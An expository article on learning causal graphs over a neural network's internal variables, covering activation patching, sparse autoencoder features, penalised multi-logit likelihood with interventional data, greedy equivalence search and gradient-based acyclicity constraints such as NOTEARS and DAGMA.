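# Learning a causal graph over a neural network's internal variables from interventions and discretised activations

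## Causal graphs, interventions and activation patching

Causal structure learning is a branch of statistics that uses data to estimate which variables in a system directly influence which others. It represents each direct influence as an arrow in a graph. Geneticists, for example, use it to try to work out which genes regulate which others, by switching off some genes and measuring the activity of the rest. A trained neural network seems even better suited to these methods, because a researcher can overwrite any value inside it during a run and record every other value. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour, already run thousands of such experiments. It is less clear whether causal structure learning can turn the results into a trustworthy graph.

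### Why observation leaves arrows undirected

A directed acyclic graph, or DAG, is a set of nodes and arrows in which no path of arrows leads back to its start. A node's parents are the nodes with an arrow into it, and its ancestors are all the nodes that reach it by some path. Gu, Fu and Zhou (2014), in *Penalized Estimation of Directed Acyclic Graphs From Discrete Data*, start from the standard link between such a graph and a probability distribution. Each variable depends directly on its parents alone, so the joint probability is a product with one factor per node:

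p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

For the chain A → B → C, this gives p(a) p(b | a) p(c | b). The missing arrow from A to C means that, once B is known, the value of A provides no further information about C.

The trouble is that different graphs can fit the same distribution. With two variables, X → Y corresponds to p(x) p(y | x) and Y → X to p(y) p(x | y), and any joint distribution factors both ways. An example from Squires, Wang and Uhler (2019), in *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets*, makes this concrete. Let X be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y equal X plus independent normal noise of variance 1. Y then has variance 2. Now build the data the other way round: draw Y with variance 2, and set X to half of Y plus noise of variance 0.5. The joint distribution is exactly the same, so no quantity of passively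 collected data separates the two. (Some non-Gaussian or nonlinear models do give the direction away, but only to someone willing to assume them.)

Two directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) are Markov equivalent if they encode the same conditional independences. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (Yang, Katcoff and Uhler, 2018) gives the usual test, which is whether the two DAGs have the same adjacent pairs and the same v-structures. A v-structure is a pair of non-adjacent nodes that both point into a third. So A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C are equivalent to each other but not to A → B ← C.

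An experiment can distinguish X → Y from Y → X. If the experimenter forces X to equal 3 regardless of Y, then Y shifts to mean 3 and variance 1 under X → Y, but stays at mean 0 and variance 2 under Y → X. Forcing X in this way is a perfect intervention. It replaces the factor p(x | parents of x) in the product above with a distribution the experimenter chooses, and leaves every other factor unchanged. In the graph, it deletes all the arrows into X.

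An imperfect intervention changes how a node responds to its parents without cutting it off from them. Squires and colleagues contrast a gene knockout, which sets expression to zero, with a treatment that only inhibits expression. Yang and colleagues proved that imperfect interventions narrow down the graph exactly as far as perfect ones when observational data are also available. Without observational data, they can fail completely. For example, given only one dataset with an imperfect intervention on X and another with an imperfect intervention on Y, X → Y and Y → X are indistinguishable because there is no observational dataset to rule out either. For a neural network, observational data are easy to collect by running the unmodified network.

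### A transformer as a deterministic causal model

The transformer is the architecture behind current language models. It splits text into tokens and keeps, at each token position, a vector that researchers call the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write one layer as two additions, leaving out normalisation steps:

h′ = h + Attn(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

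Here h is the residual stream on entry. The attention module, Attn, sums the outputs of several attention heads, which run in parallel and move information between token positions. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position separately. Every module adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth equals the input embedding plus the outputs of all earlier modules.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network as a structural causal model. Such a model has exogenous variables, which are set randomly from outside, and endogenous variables, which are each a deterministic function of their parents. The input text is exogenous and every activation is endogenous, so "the compute graph is the causal graph". Masking in the attention heads prevents later token positions from being parents of earlier ones. *Certified Interventional Fidelity*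 (Asiaee, 2026) stresses that the input and the intervention together determine everything else. Any distribution of activations therefore comes from the distribution of prompts the researcher chose. Each node also has only one possible value given all its parents, a degenerate case that many structure-learning theorems exclude.

McGrath and colleagues remark that the difficulties here are nearly the reverse of those in ordinary causal analysis. Every parameter of the true model is available and experiments are fast, but there are a huge number of variables and they have no obvious meaning. The X and Y puzzle is also different. Within a single pass a later layer cannot influence an earlier one, so the computation order gives the direction of any arrow between layers, but not whether the arrow exists. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to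 Generalise*, give the example that activations at some layer may predict that a model will refuse a request only because an earlier layer drives both the activations and the refusal.

### Candidate nodes

The architecture does not determine which quantities should be the nodes of the causal graph. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists the options from coarse to fine: the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of an MLP or an attention head, a single neuron, or a sparse autoencoder feature. The coarse nodes are long vectors, which are awkward to use with methods that require a number or a category. A neuron's activation is a single number, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so arrows between them are hard to interpret.

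A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network trained to get around this. It takes an activation vector h and computes a much longer vector z = σ(Wh + b), where σ is a simple nonlinearity, then reconstructs the activation as ĥ = Vz + c. The training loss penalises both reconstruction error and having many nonzero entries in z. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of V is its direction in activation space. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable concept. The reconstruction is never exact and leaves an error h − ĥ. To intervene on a feature, *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shifts h along the feature's direction by the desired change and keeps the error the same. Steering, which adds a fixed amount along that direction, is what statisticians call an imperfect intervention, because the result still depends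 on everything upstream.

SAEs are one of several ways to get linear features; *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) lists principal component analysis and learned rotations as others. Two SAEs trained on the same data can also learn different features. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one. A causal graph over SAE features therefore depends on which SAE is used.

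Guo and colleagues also measured how badly recorded feature activations can mislead about interventions. They set single features to zero in four model–SAE pairs from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When this affected the model's answer, predictions from the network's gradients got the sign of the effect right in 91–97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, a regression of the output on the recorded feature, were right in only 17–35%. Part of that failure probably comes from features active only at earlier token positions, for which a probe on the last position predicts no change. More fundamentally, they prove that because natural prompts vary the activations along only some directions, data from those prompts do not constrain how the network responds to an intervention along the others.

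### Activation patching

The standard experiment is activation patching. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs a model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwrites one MLP output with the saved version, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every component shows where the model handles the landmark. The change normally spreads to everything downstream, but a refinement called path patching confines it to a single receiving component.

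Noising puts activations from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to find which ones break the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to find which ones restore it. Suppose component C needs both A and B. Noising either one breaks C, but denoising only one doesn't restore C, because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough for C, denoising either one restores C, but noising only one doesn't break it. A researcher who patches components one at a time in one direction can therefore miss real parents.

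There is also the question of what to write in. McGrath and colleagues define the main choices:

- Zero ablation writes zero.
- Mean ablation writes the node's average over a set of prompts.
- Noise ablation writes the value the node takes when the input has random noise added.
- Resample ablation writes the value the node takes on another prompt, drawn at random.

Zero, mean and resample ablation all cut the node off from its parents, so each is a perfect intervention. Only resample ablation resembles a randomised intervention, because it draws the node's value from its own natural distribution, independently of the current prompt, much as a trial assigns treatments by lot. Zero and mean ablation set the node to a constant. Zero has no special meaning for most activations and can push the network far from its usual states. The mean can be a value the node never takes, as when a feature is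 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, which gives a mean of 1. If activations are discretised into levels, a constant patch also tests only one of them.

Resampling has this status only if the second prompt is drawn independently. The Louvre and Colosseum prompts are identical except for the landmark, so a patch between them still carries everything they share. Resampling is also noisy. McGrath and colleagues used patches from 15 alternative prompts and saw large differences between patches.

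Even an independently drawn replacement value depends on the pool of prompts it comes from. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If every prompt is an English sentence about a landmark, patching will not identify the components that track English. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that papers often leave their choices of replacement value, metric and reference distribution implicit. Asiaee addresses this by making the distribution of interventions part of the claim. Swapping each internal variable with probability 0.1 is a milder test than swapping each with probability 0.5, and an explanation may pass one test and fail the other.

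### Three things people mean by "the graph"

The first is the wiring, meaning which components take input from which. The architecture fixes it, so it doesn't need to be estimated. The wiring is also dense. In a transformer with 12 layers, each with one attention module and one MLP, every module receives the sum of all earlier outputs, so all 276 pairs among the 24 modules have an arrow.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the computational graph whose components jointly contribute to a particular behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) similarly distinguishes the full computation graph from the sparse subgraph that often suffices for one task. A circuit is always relative to a task, a set of prompts and a patching method. The patching method matters because, as Joshi and colleagues note, ablating a circuit shows an effect for the ablation chosen and does not establish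 that the behaviour is located in that circuit and nowhere else.

The other graph worth estimating has derived variables as its nodes, such as SAE features or binned activations. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, estimate one by sparse linear regression between features in different layers. The arrows in such a graph need not match direct connections in the network, and they depend on which variables the researcher includes. If A influences C only through B, the graph has no arrow from A to C when B is included, but it must have one when B is left out.

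Both of these graphs need a threshold. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, observes that intervening on individual neurons reveals a link from each one to all the neurons downstream, which merely reproduces the architecture. Almost every neuron affects almost every later one, even if only slightly. Bleher includes an arrow only when the change in the target exceeds a margin scaled to that target. A significance test alone would not exclude tiny effects, because with enough prompts any nonzero average effect becomes significant. The size of the margin is a judgement, and researchers who choose different margins will recover different graphs from the same network.

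### What the statistical methods assume

Interpretability papers seldom state the assumptions under which their causal claims hold. Lin and Liu audited ten papers and found no section devoted to these assumptions. A wider check of 30, based on titles and abstracts, also found none. They picked the papers by hand, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common this is across the field. Papers on structure learning state their assumptions more explicitly, but five of the usual ones are doubtful, or at least need checking, inside a neural network.

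Most methods require known intervention targets. Squires and colleagues show that unknown targets can leave the causal direction ambiguous. If an intervention in the earlier X → Y example weakens Y's response, so that Y is now half of X plus noise of variance 1.75, Y's variance is still 2, and the data look exactly as they would under Y → X with an intervention on X. Knowing that the experimenter intervened on Y rules out Y → X. In a network, the researcher knows which activation was overwritten, though a patch can have off-target effects.

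The causal graph of a single forward pass is acyclic by construction. When a model generates text, however, each output token becomes part of the next input, so a graph that merges a component's activations across steps may contain loops.

Methods for discrete data need categorical nodes. Activations are continuous, so somebody has to choose the bins.

The usual methods also assume no hidden common causes, meaning that no variable outside the graph affects two nodes inside it. Any selection of heads or features leaves something out, even if it is only the SAE's reconstruction error. Yin and colleagues say that this assumption and the assumption of independent noise hold only approximately in a transformer, and they present their regression as a surrogate for the computation.

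Finally, the method assumes that effects do not cancel. If A raises C directly and lowers it by the same amount through B, A and C look independent in the data, and the method misses the real arrow between them. Squires and colleagues repeat the standard defence that exact cancellation has probability zero when the parameters are arbitrary, but a trained network's parameters are not arbitrary. McGrath and colleagues found that later layers adjusted when an attention layer was knocked out, and at middle depths this restored about 70% of the lost effect on the model's preferred token.

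## Penalised likelihood for categorical nodes

Patching runs with binned activations produce data in which each node takes one of a few levels and, in some rows, the experimenter has set one of the nodes. Gu and colleagues developed a method for this kind of data, with networks of genes and proteins in mind. Their method is score-based. It searches for the DAG with the best score, where the score rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity. The main alternative is a constraint-based method such as the PC algorithm, which runs many tests of conditional independence and keeps the graphs compatible with the results.

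### Modelling a node given its parents

A regression can't use the levels low, medium and high directly because they are not numbers. They are usually dummy coded first, which turns a node with r levels into r − 1 variables that are each 0 or 1. With three levels, low might be (1, 0), medium (0, 1) and high (0, 0). The level coded as all zeros is the reference level, which is chosen arbitrarily.

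The most general model of a node given its parents is a full table, with a separate probability distribution for every combination of parent levels. Four parents with three levels each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. A three-level node needs two free probabilities for each combination, so the table has 162 parameters. A fifth three-level parent would triple that to 486, and most combinations would have few data rows or none.

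Gu and colleagues replace the table with a multi-logit model, which is logistic regression for more than two outcomes. Each level ℓ of the node has a total s(ℓ), and its probability is the exponential of that total divided by the sum over all r levels:

s(ℓ) = b(ℓ) + Σᵢ xᵢ · β(ℓ, i)

P(node = ℓ | parents) = exp s(ℓ) / [exp s(1) + … + exp s(r)]

Here xᵢ is the dummy vector of parent i, β(ℓ, i) is a coefficient vector of the same length, and b(ℓ) is an intercept. If i is not a parent, β(ℓ, i) is zero for every ℓ. In the four-parent example, Gu and colleagues count 2 + 4 × 6 = 26 parameters, because there are two free intercepts and each parent has two coefficients for each of the node's three levels. Only 18 are independent, because adding the same amount to all three totals changes no probability, and the penalty described below forces the coefficients to sum to zero across the node's levels.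 A fifth parent adds six parameters on their count, compared with 324 for a full probability table.

Aragam, Gu and Zhou (2017), in *Learning Large-Scale Bayesian Networks with the sparsebn Package*, print the fitted coefficients for a protein called RAF, whose only parent in one estimated graph is another protein, PKA. In this model PKA suppresses RAF, since the probability that RAF is high falls from 71% when PKA is low to 9% when PKA is medium and 3% when PKA is high.

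The multi-logit method saves parameters by assuming that the parents' contributions to the log-odds add up, so one parent's effect is the same whatever the levels of the others. This is a reasonable approximation for a node that switches on only when both its parents are on. It fails for exclusive or, where a node is on when exactly one of two parents is on. If the parents are independent fair coin flips, neither alone shifts the odds, so the best additive fit has zero coefficients for both and the method misses both arrows. Exclusive or may be rare in practice. On data simulated from full tables, with the true node order supplied, the multi-logit method came closer to the true graph than K2, a full-table method, on six of eight standard networks.

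### Leaving out a node's own rows

When the experimenter sets a node, its level in that row carries no information about its parents. Gu and colleagues therefore compute each node's part of the log-likelihood only from the rows where that node was not set. The excluded rows still count for every other node, including the set node's children.

This rule lets the data orient arrows. Suppose A is a fair coin flip and B copies A with probability 0.9. The table shows the best log-likelihood each graph can reach, ignoring sampling noise.

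| Data | A → B | B → A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unmodified rows | −101.8 | −101.8 |
| 100 unmodified rows and 100 with A set by coin flip | −134.3 | −171.1 |
| 100 unmodified rows and 100 with B set by coin flip | −171.1 | −191.5 |

The unmodified rows can't distinguish the two graphs. When the experimenter sets A, B still follows it, so A → B predicts B well in all 200 rows. Under B → A, the experimenter determines A in the rows where A is set, and B is a coin flip, so the graph can't explain why they match. The rows where B is set also favour the true graph, A → B, because B → A wrongly implies that A should follow B.

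Cooper and Yoo (2013), in *Causal Discovery from a Mixture of Experimental and Observational Data*, had already worked out this rule for categorical nodes, in a paper first presented in 1999. They use the full table and take a Bayesian approach. Instead of estimating the probabilities in the table, they average over all possible values, weighted by a prior called the Dirichlet distribution. The probability of the data given a graph is then a product with one factor for each node and each combination of its parents' levels:

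Γ(α) / Γ(α + N) × Πₖ Γ(αₖ + Nₖ) / Γ(αₖ)

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. Nₖ is the number of rows in which the experimenter did not set the node and it took level k while its parents had that combination of levels. These rows count whether or not the experimenter set the parents. N is the sum of the Nₖ. The αₖ act like counts of rows seen in advance, and α is their sum. In the worked example, which has 11 rows and two binary nodes, the experimenter set the second node in four rows, so its counts come from the other seven.

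Cooper and Yoo's score needs no separate penalty, because averaging over the table already penalises graphs with many parameters. It can also give the probability that a particular arrow exists, by summing the probabilities of all graphs that contain it, whereas Gu and colleagues' method returns only single graphs. However, the number of graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of nodes. Cooper and Yoo also handle interventions that may not take full effect, such as assigning a drug to a patient who may not take it, by adding the intended value to the graph as an extra parent of the targeted node.

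All of this requires labels showing which node the experimenter set in each row. In *Characterization and Greedy Learning of Interventional Markov Equivalence Classes*, Hauser and Bühlmann (2011) ran a standard algorithm without these labels, treating every row as if no node had been set. More data made the estimated graphs worse when interventions set four nodes at a time, but made little difference when they set single nodes. Missing labels may be possible to estimate. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) estimates the targets together with the graph, penalising the number of arrows and the number of targets separately. It assumes linear relationships with Gaussian noise, so it does not apply directly to categorical nodes.

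### A penalty on whole arrows

Adding an arrow never lowers the best achievable likelihood, so likelihood alone would favour a graph with as many arrows as acyclicity allows. Gu and colleagues therefore minimise

−log-likelihood + λ Σ ‖β(i → j)‖

over all acyclic graphs. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes. β(i → j) collects every coefficient that describes the influence of i on j, and ‖·‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of squares. Between two three-level nodes this group has six coefficients. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

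The ordinary lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of all coefficients, so it can set each one to zero separately. If it sets four of the six to zero and keeps two, the arrow remains. A single zero means only that one level of the parent has the same effect as the reference level on one level of the child, and that coefficient might not be zero with a different reference level. The arrow is absent only if all six are zero, and this condition does not depend on the coding.

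The group norm penalty either sets all six coefficients to zero or keeps them all in the model. For an arrow not yet in the graph, the algorithm computes the gradient of the log-likelihood, which measures how quickly the fit would improve as the six coefficients moved away from zero. If the length of this gradient is at most λ, the algorithm leaves the arrow out. Suppose all six entries of the gradient equal 1 and λ is 2. The gradient's length is √6, or about 2.45, so the algorithm adds the arrow. A lasso with the same λ would compare each entry with 2 separately and leave all six coefficients at zero. The group penalty can therefore detect an influence spread thinly over several levels when the lasso would miss it.

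### Searching for an acyclic graph

Without the ban on cycles, this would be a convex problem with a single best value. The ban couples all the nodes and makes the problem hard. Gu and colleagues use blockwise coordinate descent, which improves a few coefficients at a time while holding the rest fixed. The block is a pair of nodes i and j, because at most one of i → j and j → i can exist. For each pair, the algorithm does the following:

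1. It checks by breadth-first search whether i → j would close a cycle with the arrows currently in the graph, and does the same for j → i.
2. If one direction would close a cycle, it sets that direction's coefficients to zero and optimises the other's.
3. If neither would, it optimises each direction with the other set to zero, and keeps the one with the lower total.

The penalty can still set the coefficients for the remaining direction to zero, which leaves the pair unconnected. With 100 nodes, one sweep covers 4,950 pairs. The algorithm optimises a group of coefficients by approximating the log-likelihood with a quadratic, which gives a simple formula for the best penalised solution. It then shortens the step if the full step would not improve the true objective enough.

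After each sweep, an inner loop repeatedly updates only the arrows now in the graph. It can delete arrows but cannot add or reverse them, so it cannot create a cycle. Gu and colleagues show that this loop converges to the best coefficients for those arrows, but they have no such result for the outer sweeps. The algorithm stops when another sweep leaves the set of arrows unchanged, and they report no convergence problems in their examples. The result may be only a local optimum. An early mistake can block a correct arrow until the algorithm removes the arrows that would form a cycle with it, so the order of the pairs can matter. Gu and colleagues chose this order at random in the simulations.

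Qing Zhou, one of Gu's co-authors, later helped develop a method that searches over orderings of the nodes instead (Ye, Amini and Zhou, 2022, *Distributed Learning of Generalized Linear Causal Networks*). It starts with an ordering, fits the best graph in which every arrow follows it, and then tries reversing a random stretch of the ordering. It sometimes accepts a worse ordering, which helps it escape local optima. It needs no cycle check, because arrows that all follow one ordering can't form a cycle.

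Hauser and Bühlmann's Greedy Interventional Equivalence Search (GIES) searches over classes of graphs that are indistinguishable under the available interventions. It starts with no arrows, then adds, removes and reverses arrows one at a time, in three phases, until no step improves the score. All graphs in a class must have the same score. Hauser and Bühlmann use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which is the log-likelihood minus ½ log n for each free parameter, where n is the number of rows. Gu and colleagues' penalty depends on the sizes of the coefficients, so equivalent graphs are not guaranteed to score the same.

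In simulations with up to 20 nodes, GIES had the same median SHD as an exact search in 10 of 12 settings and was much faster. But *Permutation-based Causal Inference Algorithms with Interventions* (2017) proves that GIES can fail to find the right class even with unlimited data. Hauser and Bühlmann's tests also used only Gaussian models, and *The interventional Bayesian Gaussian equivalent score for Bayesian causal inference* (2022) notes that interventions can break the Gaussian assumption. If a researcher can intervene on every node, each graph is alone in its class and GIES becomes an ordinary greedy search over DAGs, so there is less need for it.

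### Choosing the penalty strength

The algorithm produces a path of graphs, one for each value of λ. The simulations use 40 values, from the smallest λ that removes every arrow down to 1% of it. Each solution is the starting point for the next. Because Gu and colleagues expect sparse graphs, they stop when a graph has more than three arrows per node. On the cell data described below, Aragam and colleagues' software returned eight graphs, with 0, 6, 9, 13, 15, 21, 30 and 38 arrows.

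To choose a graph from the path, Gu and colleagues refit every graph without the penalty. For each step along the path, they divide the gain in log-likelihood by the number of arrows added. They then choose the densest graph whose last step gained at least 0.3 times as much per arrow as the best step.

The threshold is 0.3 for all the results, and no theoretical reason is given for it. Because it is relative to the best step, a few very strong arrows raise the cutoff for all the others. A weak but real arrow might therefore be kept in one graph and dropped from another that contains a stronger one.

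Gu and colleagues distrust BIC, the more common way to choose λ, because it seems unstable. In their simulations, a hill-climbing algorithm scored by BIC predicted more than 2,000 arrows for a network with 199. They also cite another study in which BIC selected too few arrows. This is indirect evidence, since hill climbing with BIC differs from using BIC to choose a point on the penalised path. Ye and colleagues later used BIC to choose λ. Aragam and colleagues say that how best to choose λ remains an open problem when there are many nodes and few rows, and that cross-validation performs poorly in that case.

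### What the theorems guarantee

Gu and colleagues prove two theorems about what happens as the number of rows n grows while the number of nodes stays fixed. The data include a block of rows for each node, in which the experimenter sets only that node, and a block of unmodified rows. Both theorems need the following conditions:

- The block for every node grows faster than √n. With a million rows in total, this suggests well over a thousand interventions on each node.
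- The true parameters are natural. This means that whenever A is an ancestor of C, C still depends on A when the experimenter sets A.
- The true parameters lie in the interior of the parameter space. In the multi-logit model, this excludes probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which would need infinite coefficients.
- Each node's distribution given its parents determines its parameters uniquely, and its log-likelihood is smooth and strictly concave. Gu and colleagues state that the multi-logit model meets this condition.

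The parameters are not natural if A's direct effect on C exactly cancels its effect through B. Naturalness is still a weaker assumption than the usual one, faithfulness, which rules out every independence that does not follow from the graph. Suppose A raises C, and another node D raises A but lowers C directly. In unmodified rows the two influences can cancel, so A and C look independent and faithfulness fails. Setting A removes D's influence on A, which makes A's effect on C visible, so the parameters can still be natural.

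The first theorem, on identifiability, is that only the true parameters reproduce the distributions under interventions on every node. Also, for any particular wrong parameter value, the probability that the true value has the higher likelihood tends to 1. So if the experimenter intervenes on every node, no other graph is equivalent to the true one.

By the second theorem, if λ also grows more slowly than √n, the penalised objective has a global optimum whose distance from the true parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Once each node has enough interventions, unmodified rows also improve the estimate, because the rate depends on the total n.

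This result concerns the coefficients and does not guarantee the right set of arrows. The estimated coefficient of an absent arrow can approach zero without reaching it, and any nonzero coefficient puts an arrow in the graph. The condition on λ makes this likely. An absent arrow stays out only if the length of its gradient is at most λ, but in large samples that gradient is random noise of order √n, and the theorem requires λ to be much smaller than √n. The optimum should therefore contain all the true arrows, along with false ones that have tiny coefficients. A stronger penalty or a cutoff for small coefficients might remove the false arrows, but the theorem covers neither.

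The theorem also concerns the global optimum, which coordinate descent may not find. It requires many more rows of data than nodes, because each node needs many interventions of its own. Gu and colleagues suggest using unmodified data to split a large network into disconnected parts, then intervening within each part.

### Results on simulated networks

Gu and colleagues simulated networks with 50 and 100 binary nodes, with 20 data sets per setting. They used four types of graph:

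- Bipartite graphs have arrows only from a top group of nodes to a bottom group.
- Scale-free networks have a few nodes with very many connections.
- Small-world networks consist mostly of local clusters with some long-range links.
- Random DAGs have no special structure.

The small-world networks had two arrows per node and the others about one. The experimenter set each node in either one or five rows, and there were no unmodified rows. With so few interventions per node, the theorems offer little support for these results. The data came from a multi-logit model, which favours the method, and the effects were strong enough that a node with one parent matched its parent's level with probability 0.88.

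The comparison with the PC algorithm covers only the networks with 100 nodes. PC leaves some edges undirected, so its SHD has a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound counts undirected edges between truly connected nodes as correct, and the upper bound counts them as reversed. The table gives the average SHD for each method. The "best on path" column shows the graph closest to the truth, which a researcher can identify only if they know the true graph.

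| Graph type | Rows | True arrows | Best on path | Chosen by the rule | PC bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bipartite | 100 | 100 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 80.3–98.7 |
| Bipartite | 500 | 100 | 23.8 | 32.9 | 47.5–74.6 |
| Scale-free | 100 | 99 | 30.8 | 31.5 | 46.5–96.0 |
| Scale-free | 500 | 99 | 14.5 | 19.8 | 28.6–99.5 |
| Small-world | 100 | 200 | 157.9 | 160.1 | 146.0–191.3 |
| Small-world | 500 | 200 | 118.2 | 124.5 | 132.2–158.4 |
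| Random DAG | 100 | about 102 | 55.4 | 66.5 | 53.0–81.8 |
| Random DAG | 500 | 102 | 29.8 | 39.6 | 18.6–42.9 |

In five of the eight settings, the penalised method did better than even PC's lower bound. In the other three (small-world networks with 100 rows, and random DAGs with 100 or 500 rows), it fell within PC's range. Gu and colleagues describe the shortfall against PC's lower bound as slight. That is fair for random DAGs with 100 rows but not with 500, where the lower bound is 18.6 and the penalised method's best graph has an SHD of 29.8. Standard PC does not use the intervention labels, so part of the penalised method's advantage in the five settings probably comes from the labels rather than the penalty.

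An empty graph is a useful baseline because its SHD equals the number of true arrows. On scale-free networks with 500 rows, the graph the rule chose reduced the SHD from 99 to about 20. On small-world networks with 100 rows, it reduced the SHD only from 200 to 160, and about half of its predicted arrows were false or reversed.

On the 50-node networks, Gu and colleagues compared their penalised method with the EE-DAG sampler, which draws many graphs from a Bayesian posterior based on full tables and keeps the arrows that appear in more than half of them. With one intervention per node, the penalised method had the lower SHD on all four graph types, for example 31.2 against 40.8 on scale-free networks when the rule chose the graph. With five interventions per node, the sampler did better, but it was too slow for 100 nodes. The penalised method computed a whole path in under 40 seconds on each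 of these networks.

The comparison with GIES is much less informative. In most of the settings with 100 nodes and 100 rows, GIES predicted about three times as many arrows as the true graph contained. But the only available software for GIES accepts continuous data, so Gu and colleagues had to transform their categorical data first. They acknowledge that using different data for the two methods could confound the comparison.

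Interventions helped when the amount of data stayed the same. Gu and colleagues started with 500 rows without interventions for 50 nodes and replaced some with interventional rows, up to ten per node. The SHD fell for all four graph types. Aragam and colleagues found that intervening on only some nodes also helped, and that accuracy improved as they covered more nodes. With no interventions, 50 rows and 200 nodes, the method still had the lowest SHD of the four methods compared. On small-world networks, however, its best graph had an SHD of 394.1 and the graph chosen by the rule had 416.5, while an empty graph would have had 400.

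### Results on cell-signalling data

Gu and colleagues also tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins and phospholipids in 5,400 human immune cells. Sachs and colleagues collected the data in 2005, using chemicals that activate or inhibit particular molecules, and sorted each measurement into low, medium or high. The interventions targeted only five of the 11 measured molecules, so the theorems do not apply here either. Gu and colleagues take the true graph to be the consensus network of causal links that biologists have established between these molecules.

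| Method | Arrows predicted | Correct | Reversed | Missing | False | SHD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised method, best on path | 17 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 14 |
| Penalised method, chosen by the rule | 14 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 15 |
| PC algorithm | 17 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Order-graph sampler | 20 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| EE-DAG sampler | 26 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 11 | 22 |

The penalised method had the lowest SHD, 14. That figure again depends on knowing the correct graph, but the rule's choice scored 15, still lower than the other methods' 17 to 22. Three of PC's eight correct arrows are undirected edges that Gu and colleagues counted as correct.

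The lead is less impressive next to an empty graph, which would score 20 on the same network. The order-graph sampler, another Bayesian method, only matches that score, and the EE-DAG sampler does worse. The benchmark is also uncertain, because these counts imply a consensus network with 20 arrows, while the version in Aragam and colleagues' software has 17. That difference is as large as the gap between the penalised method and PC. Some of the "false" arrows may also be real, because the consensus network contains only links that biologists have already established.

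## Gradient-based search for acyclic graphs

Most of the algorithms described so far change a graph a few arrows at a time and check each change for cycles. In 2018, Zheng and colleagues introduced NOTEARS, which turns the search into continuous optimisation. It gives every possible arrow a numerical weight, adjusts all the weights together by following a gradient, and uses a smooth function to push them towards an acyclic graph. Later methods added neural networks, interventions and categorical nodes.

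### A smooth measure of cycles

In NOTEARS, the weight Wᵢⱼ is the coefficient of node i in a linear regression for node j, and a weight of zero means no arrow. Brouillard, Lachapelle and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Causal Discovery from Interventional Data*, note that it assumes Gaussian noise with the same variance at every node. This amounts to minimising the squared prediction error summed over all nodes. NOTEARS adds a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights and requires h(W) = 0, where

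h(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

Here d is the number of nodes, and M = W∘W is W with every entry squared, so that negative weights can't cancel positive ones. The matrix exponential exp(M) is I + M + M²/2! + M³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry of Mᵏ sums the weights of all k-step paths from a node back to itself, where a path's weight is the product of its entries in M. If the graph has no cycles, there are no such paths, so tr(exp(M)) = tr(I) = d. Subtracting d then gives h = 0, while any cycle makes h positive.

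Suppose X → Y has weight a and Y → X has weight b. M then has a² and b² off the diagonal and zeros on it, and M² is a²b² times the identity. Odd powers contribute nothing to the trace, so

h = 2(a²b²/2! + a⁴b⁴/4! + …) = 2 cosh(ab) − 2

h is zero only if a or b is zero. When both are 1, h is about 1.09, and reducing b to 0.1 lowers it to about 0.01. The optimiser can therefore weaken one of the arrows gradually instead of choosing at the start which one to delete. It adds multiples of h and h² to the loss and increases the multipliers until h is almost zero. This is called the augmented Lagrangian method. It then deletes arrows with small weights.

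The function h becomes hard to use on larger graphs. For a cycle through ten nodes whose arrows all have an entry of 0.5 in M, h is about 3 × 10⁻⁹, so the optimiser may treat an obvious cycle as negligible. With many arrows, h can become extremely large. *Efficient Neural Causal Discovery without Acyclicity Constraints* (Lippe, Cohen and Gavves, 2021) reports a starting value of 8 × 10²¹⁶ on graphs with 1,000 nodes.

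DAGMA (2022) uses −log det(I − M) instead. *Stable Differentiable Causal Discovery* (Nazaret, Hong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is the same sum of traces with each Mᵏ divided by k rather than k!, so long cycles count for more. The ten-node cycle now scores about 0.001. In the two-node example, the function is −log(1 − a²b²), which is infinite when ab = 1 and unusable as a penalty beyond that. DAGMA takes shorter steps near this boundary, but in Nazaret and colleagues' tests it failed to converge within six hours on graphs with as few as 30 nodes.

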